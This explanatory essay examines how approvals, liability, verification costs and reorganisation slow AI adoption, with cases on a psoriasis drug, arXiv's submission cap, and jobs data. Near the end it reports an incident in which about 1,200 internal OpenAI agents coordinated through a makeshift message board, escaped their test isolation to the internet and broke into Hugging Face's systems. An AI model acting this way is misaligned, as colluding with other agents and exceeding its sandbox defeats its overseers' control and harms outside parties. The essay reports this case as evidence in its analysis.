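An invention may have to get through several stages before it has much effect. Someone has to check that it works, and a regulator may have to approve it. Companies and insurers want to know who will pay if it causes harm. Workers have to learn to use it, and their employers may have to reorganise.

An improved spam filter can skip most institutional hurdles and reach users the same day, but an AI that reads hospital scans might face all of them. If it misses a tumour, the patient could sue the hospital, the doctor or the developer. Until it is clear who would be liable, the hospital may insist that a doctor check every scan, in which case the AI would save little of the doctor's time.

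The psoriasis drug zasocitinib has been through most of these stages. The American company Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so AI helped design it, though not the kind of AI agents in use today. In December 2022, the Japanese drugmaker Takeda agreed to buy it for $4 billion upfront.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
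| Mid-stage trial | August 2021 to September 2022 | 13 |
| Sale to Takeda and preparation for larger trials | September 2022 to November 2023 | 14 |
| Larger trials, up to the first results | November 2023 to December 2025 | 25 |
| Further analysis and application for approval | December 2025 to September 2026 | 9 |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | September 2026 to March 2027 | 6 |

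In June 2026 the drug also beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison, according to Taylor's *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (2026). The FDA's decision is due in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Takeda Pharmaceutical (TAK) Gets Priority Review* reports that the FDA gave the application priority review. An ordinary review takes about four months longer. If the FDA approves the drug, insurers will still have to agree to pay for it and doctors will have to choose it over the treatments they already know.

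These stages add up to 67 months, and the FDA's review is less than a tenth of that. As with the lung drug rentosertib, biology accounts for only part of the rest. Patients in the mid-stage trial took the drug for 12 weeks, and international guidelines call for a year of safety data on drugs for long-term use. Completing both periods, one after the other, would take about 15 months. Much of the remaining time was spent finding patients, analysing data, selling the drug and preparing the next step.

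People can shorten those parts when they want to badly enough. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their COVID-19 vaccine in people in April 2020, and Britain authorised it that December. Companies overlapped stages they normally do in sequence, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials produced answers within months, which wouldn't happen with a slow disease.

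### Human checking as the scarce input

If AI produces work almost for free, the main cost may be checking whether the work is any good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. In this model, the amount people can verify limits how much useful work AI can do.

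Suppose a consultant who charges $50 an hour takes ten hours to write a report, and AI can write it for $1. If an expert who also charges $50 an hour needs two hours to check the AI's version, the total cost falls from $500 to $101. Making the AI a hundred times cheaper would save less than a dollar more. To get the cost well below $100, the company would have to make checking cheaper or stop doing it.

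Companies may be tempted to stop checking AI's work. Suppose one unchecked report in 20 contains a mistake that costs someone $5,000, an average of $250 per report. Spending $100 per report on checks that prevent these mistakes is worthwhile for society. But if customers and bystanders bear four fifths of the loss, the average cost to the company is only $50 per report, so it saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues predict that competition will push companies to use unverified AI. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, and better tools for seeing what AI systems have done.

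A shortage of people to check AI's work slows the use of AI only if someone insists on checking. Otherwise, companies may adopt AI very quickly and discover the mistakes later.

The supply of expert checkers might also shrink. People often become experts by doing routine work first, so a law firm that automates its junior lawyers' work may have fewer senior lawyers in 20 years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They add that experts who record what they know help train their own replacements. AI could partly make up for the lost experience by giving beginners realistic practice, as flight simulators do for pilots.

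The model applies best to work that is nearly as hard to check as to do. It applies much less to mathematics, where software can verify a proof if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

### The limit on papers at arXiv

In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal review, ran short of volunteer moderators to screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

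On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the site improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. The site had already restricted review articles in computer science, required new authors to be endorsed by an established one, and announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

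arXiv's limit on submissions per author didn't reduce the total number of submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October. Few researchers write more than two papers a month, and a limit on each person doesn't stop more people from submitting.

Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, objects that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. Avasthi argues that someone using AI and laboratory automation can get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

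The case supports Catalini and colleagues' argument, since writing papers now takes much less work, but screening them does not. If a moderator spends ten minutes on each paper, screening one month's 40,363 papers takes the equivalent of about 42 full-time staff. Peer review would take about 2,500 if two reviewers each spent five hours on every paper.

But arXiv's limit probably delays few important discoveries. Authors can post their papers elsewhere, and two a month is enough for most people's best work. A more serious problem may be that researchers don't have time to read so many papers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields where researchers publish more papers. AI could therefore double the number of papers without doubling the rate of progress.

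### Adoption, productivity and jobs so far

People adopted AI quickly but, at least at first, used it little. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. These figures date from before companies had useful coding agents, so usage is probably much higher now.

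A survey of executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that most companies haven't yet noticed a large effect from AI. Catalini and colleagues cite an estimate that language models could help about 80 percent of American workers with at least a tenth of their tasks. For most of those tasks, though, the models would need extra software or changes in how the organisation works. A company may even look less productive while it makes these changes, because its staff are spending time on work that hasn't produced results yet.

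The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That estimate relies on judgments of what language models could do a few years ago. It could be reasonable for those models but far too low for systems that can finish a week's work alone.

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Catalini and colleagues cite, found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly helps people. This fits the "missing junior loop", but companies may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as overhiring after the pandemic.

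The effect on total employment looks small. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off well over 1.5 million people a month. The count misses jobs that companies never advertised, and it may include layoffs that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

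All this is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about the next ten years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and the contribution doubles annually. After two years it would add 0.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth. After five years it would add 3.2 points, which would be obvious. Conversable Economist suggests that AI might also help researchers make faster progress against disease, in which case growth figures could understate its benefits.

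### How AI could get around slow institutions

AI can do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that this may create false confidence, because an AI and the AI that checks it may have the same blind spots. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, independently of one another, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 100 in 1,000 do. Checkers that work in different ways, such as a proof checker and a laboratory test, are less likely to miss the same errors.

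People can also check a sample of an AI's work. If an expert examines 300 randomly chosen pieces and finds no errors, the expert can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the pieces contain an error. The sample doesn't need to grow when the AI produces a million pieces instead of 10,000, so human checking doesn't always have to keep up with output. Sampling is not enough when a single error could be disastrous, or when the expert can't recognise the errors.

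AI might also make reorganisation faster. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. One difference is that an AI system can help plan its own introduction, rewrite old software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory.

Slow companies may lose to faster ones. If a new firm built around AI has 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year, it will have 64 percent after six years, even if none of the older firms reorganises. This is plausible in translation or software. It is much less likely in hospitals, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and patients' trust. Countries compete as well, and one that safely approved new treatments faster would give others a reason to follow. But good evidence doesn't always overcome resistance. Kapoor and colleagues say that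 self-driving cars still face opposition despite being safer than human drivers.

AI companies have the least need to wait for other institutions before using advanced AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies understand this work better than anyone. A company can use a new system in its own research before releasing it, and outsiders may not know. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies have to report. AI companies also generally don't need permission to try a new training method, whereas drug companies need it to test a new molecule on people.

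*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, even if AI improves itself. But using AI inside a company is already a kind of deployment. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running internally were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents harmed outsiders even though no customer had chosen to use them.

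### Where institutions bind

Institutions slow the use of AI most where mistakes can kill people and the law requires approval before use, as with new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. They also slow it considerably in courts and public services, which faster competitors can't easily replace. Office work is in between, because employers can adopt AI without permission but may take years to reorganise around it. Institutions do little to slow the use of AI in mathematics, most software or research inside AI companies.

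Progress could therefore be very uneven. An AI company might build ASI while most hospitals were still introducing AI systems from five years earlier. Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

The same institutions may slow AI's harms less than its benefits. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Criminals also act without seeking approval. Slow adoption is therefore a poor substitute for safety measures, especially against dangers that can begin inside a laboratory or an AI company.

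Slow adoption also affects the argument that nobody could refuse superintelligence without losing too much to rivals. If a country's hospitals, builders and schools would take 20 years to make full use of ASI, a rival that waited two years to build its own might lose little economically. The rival could still lose a great deal militarily, because governments can waive their own rules for weapons and hacking tools, and are most likely to do so when they fear falling behind.
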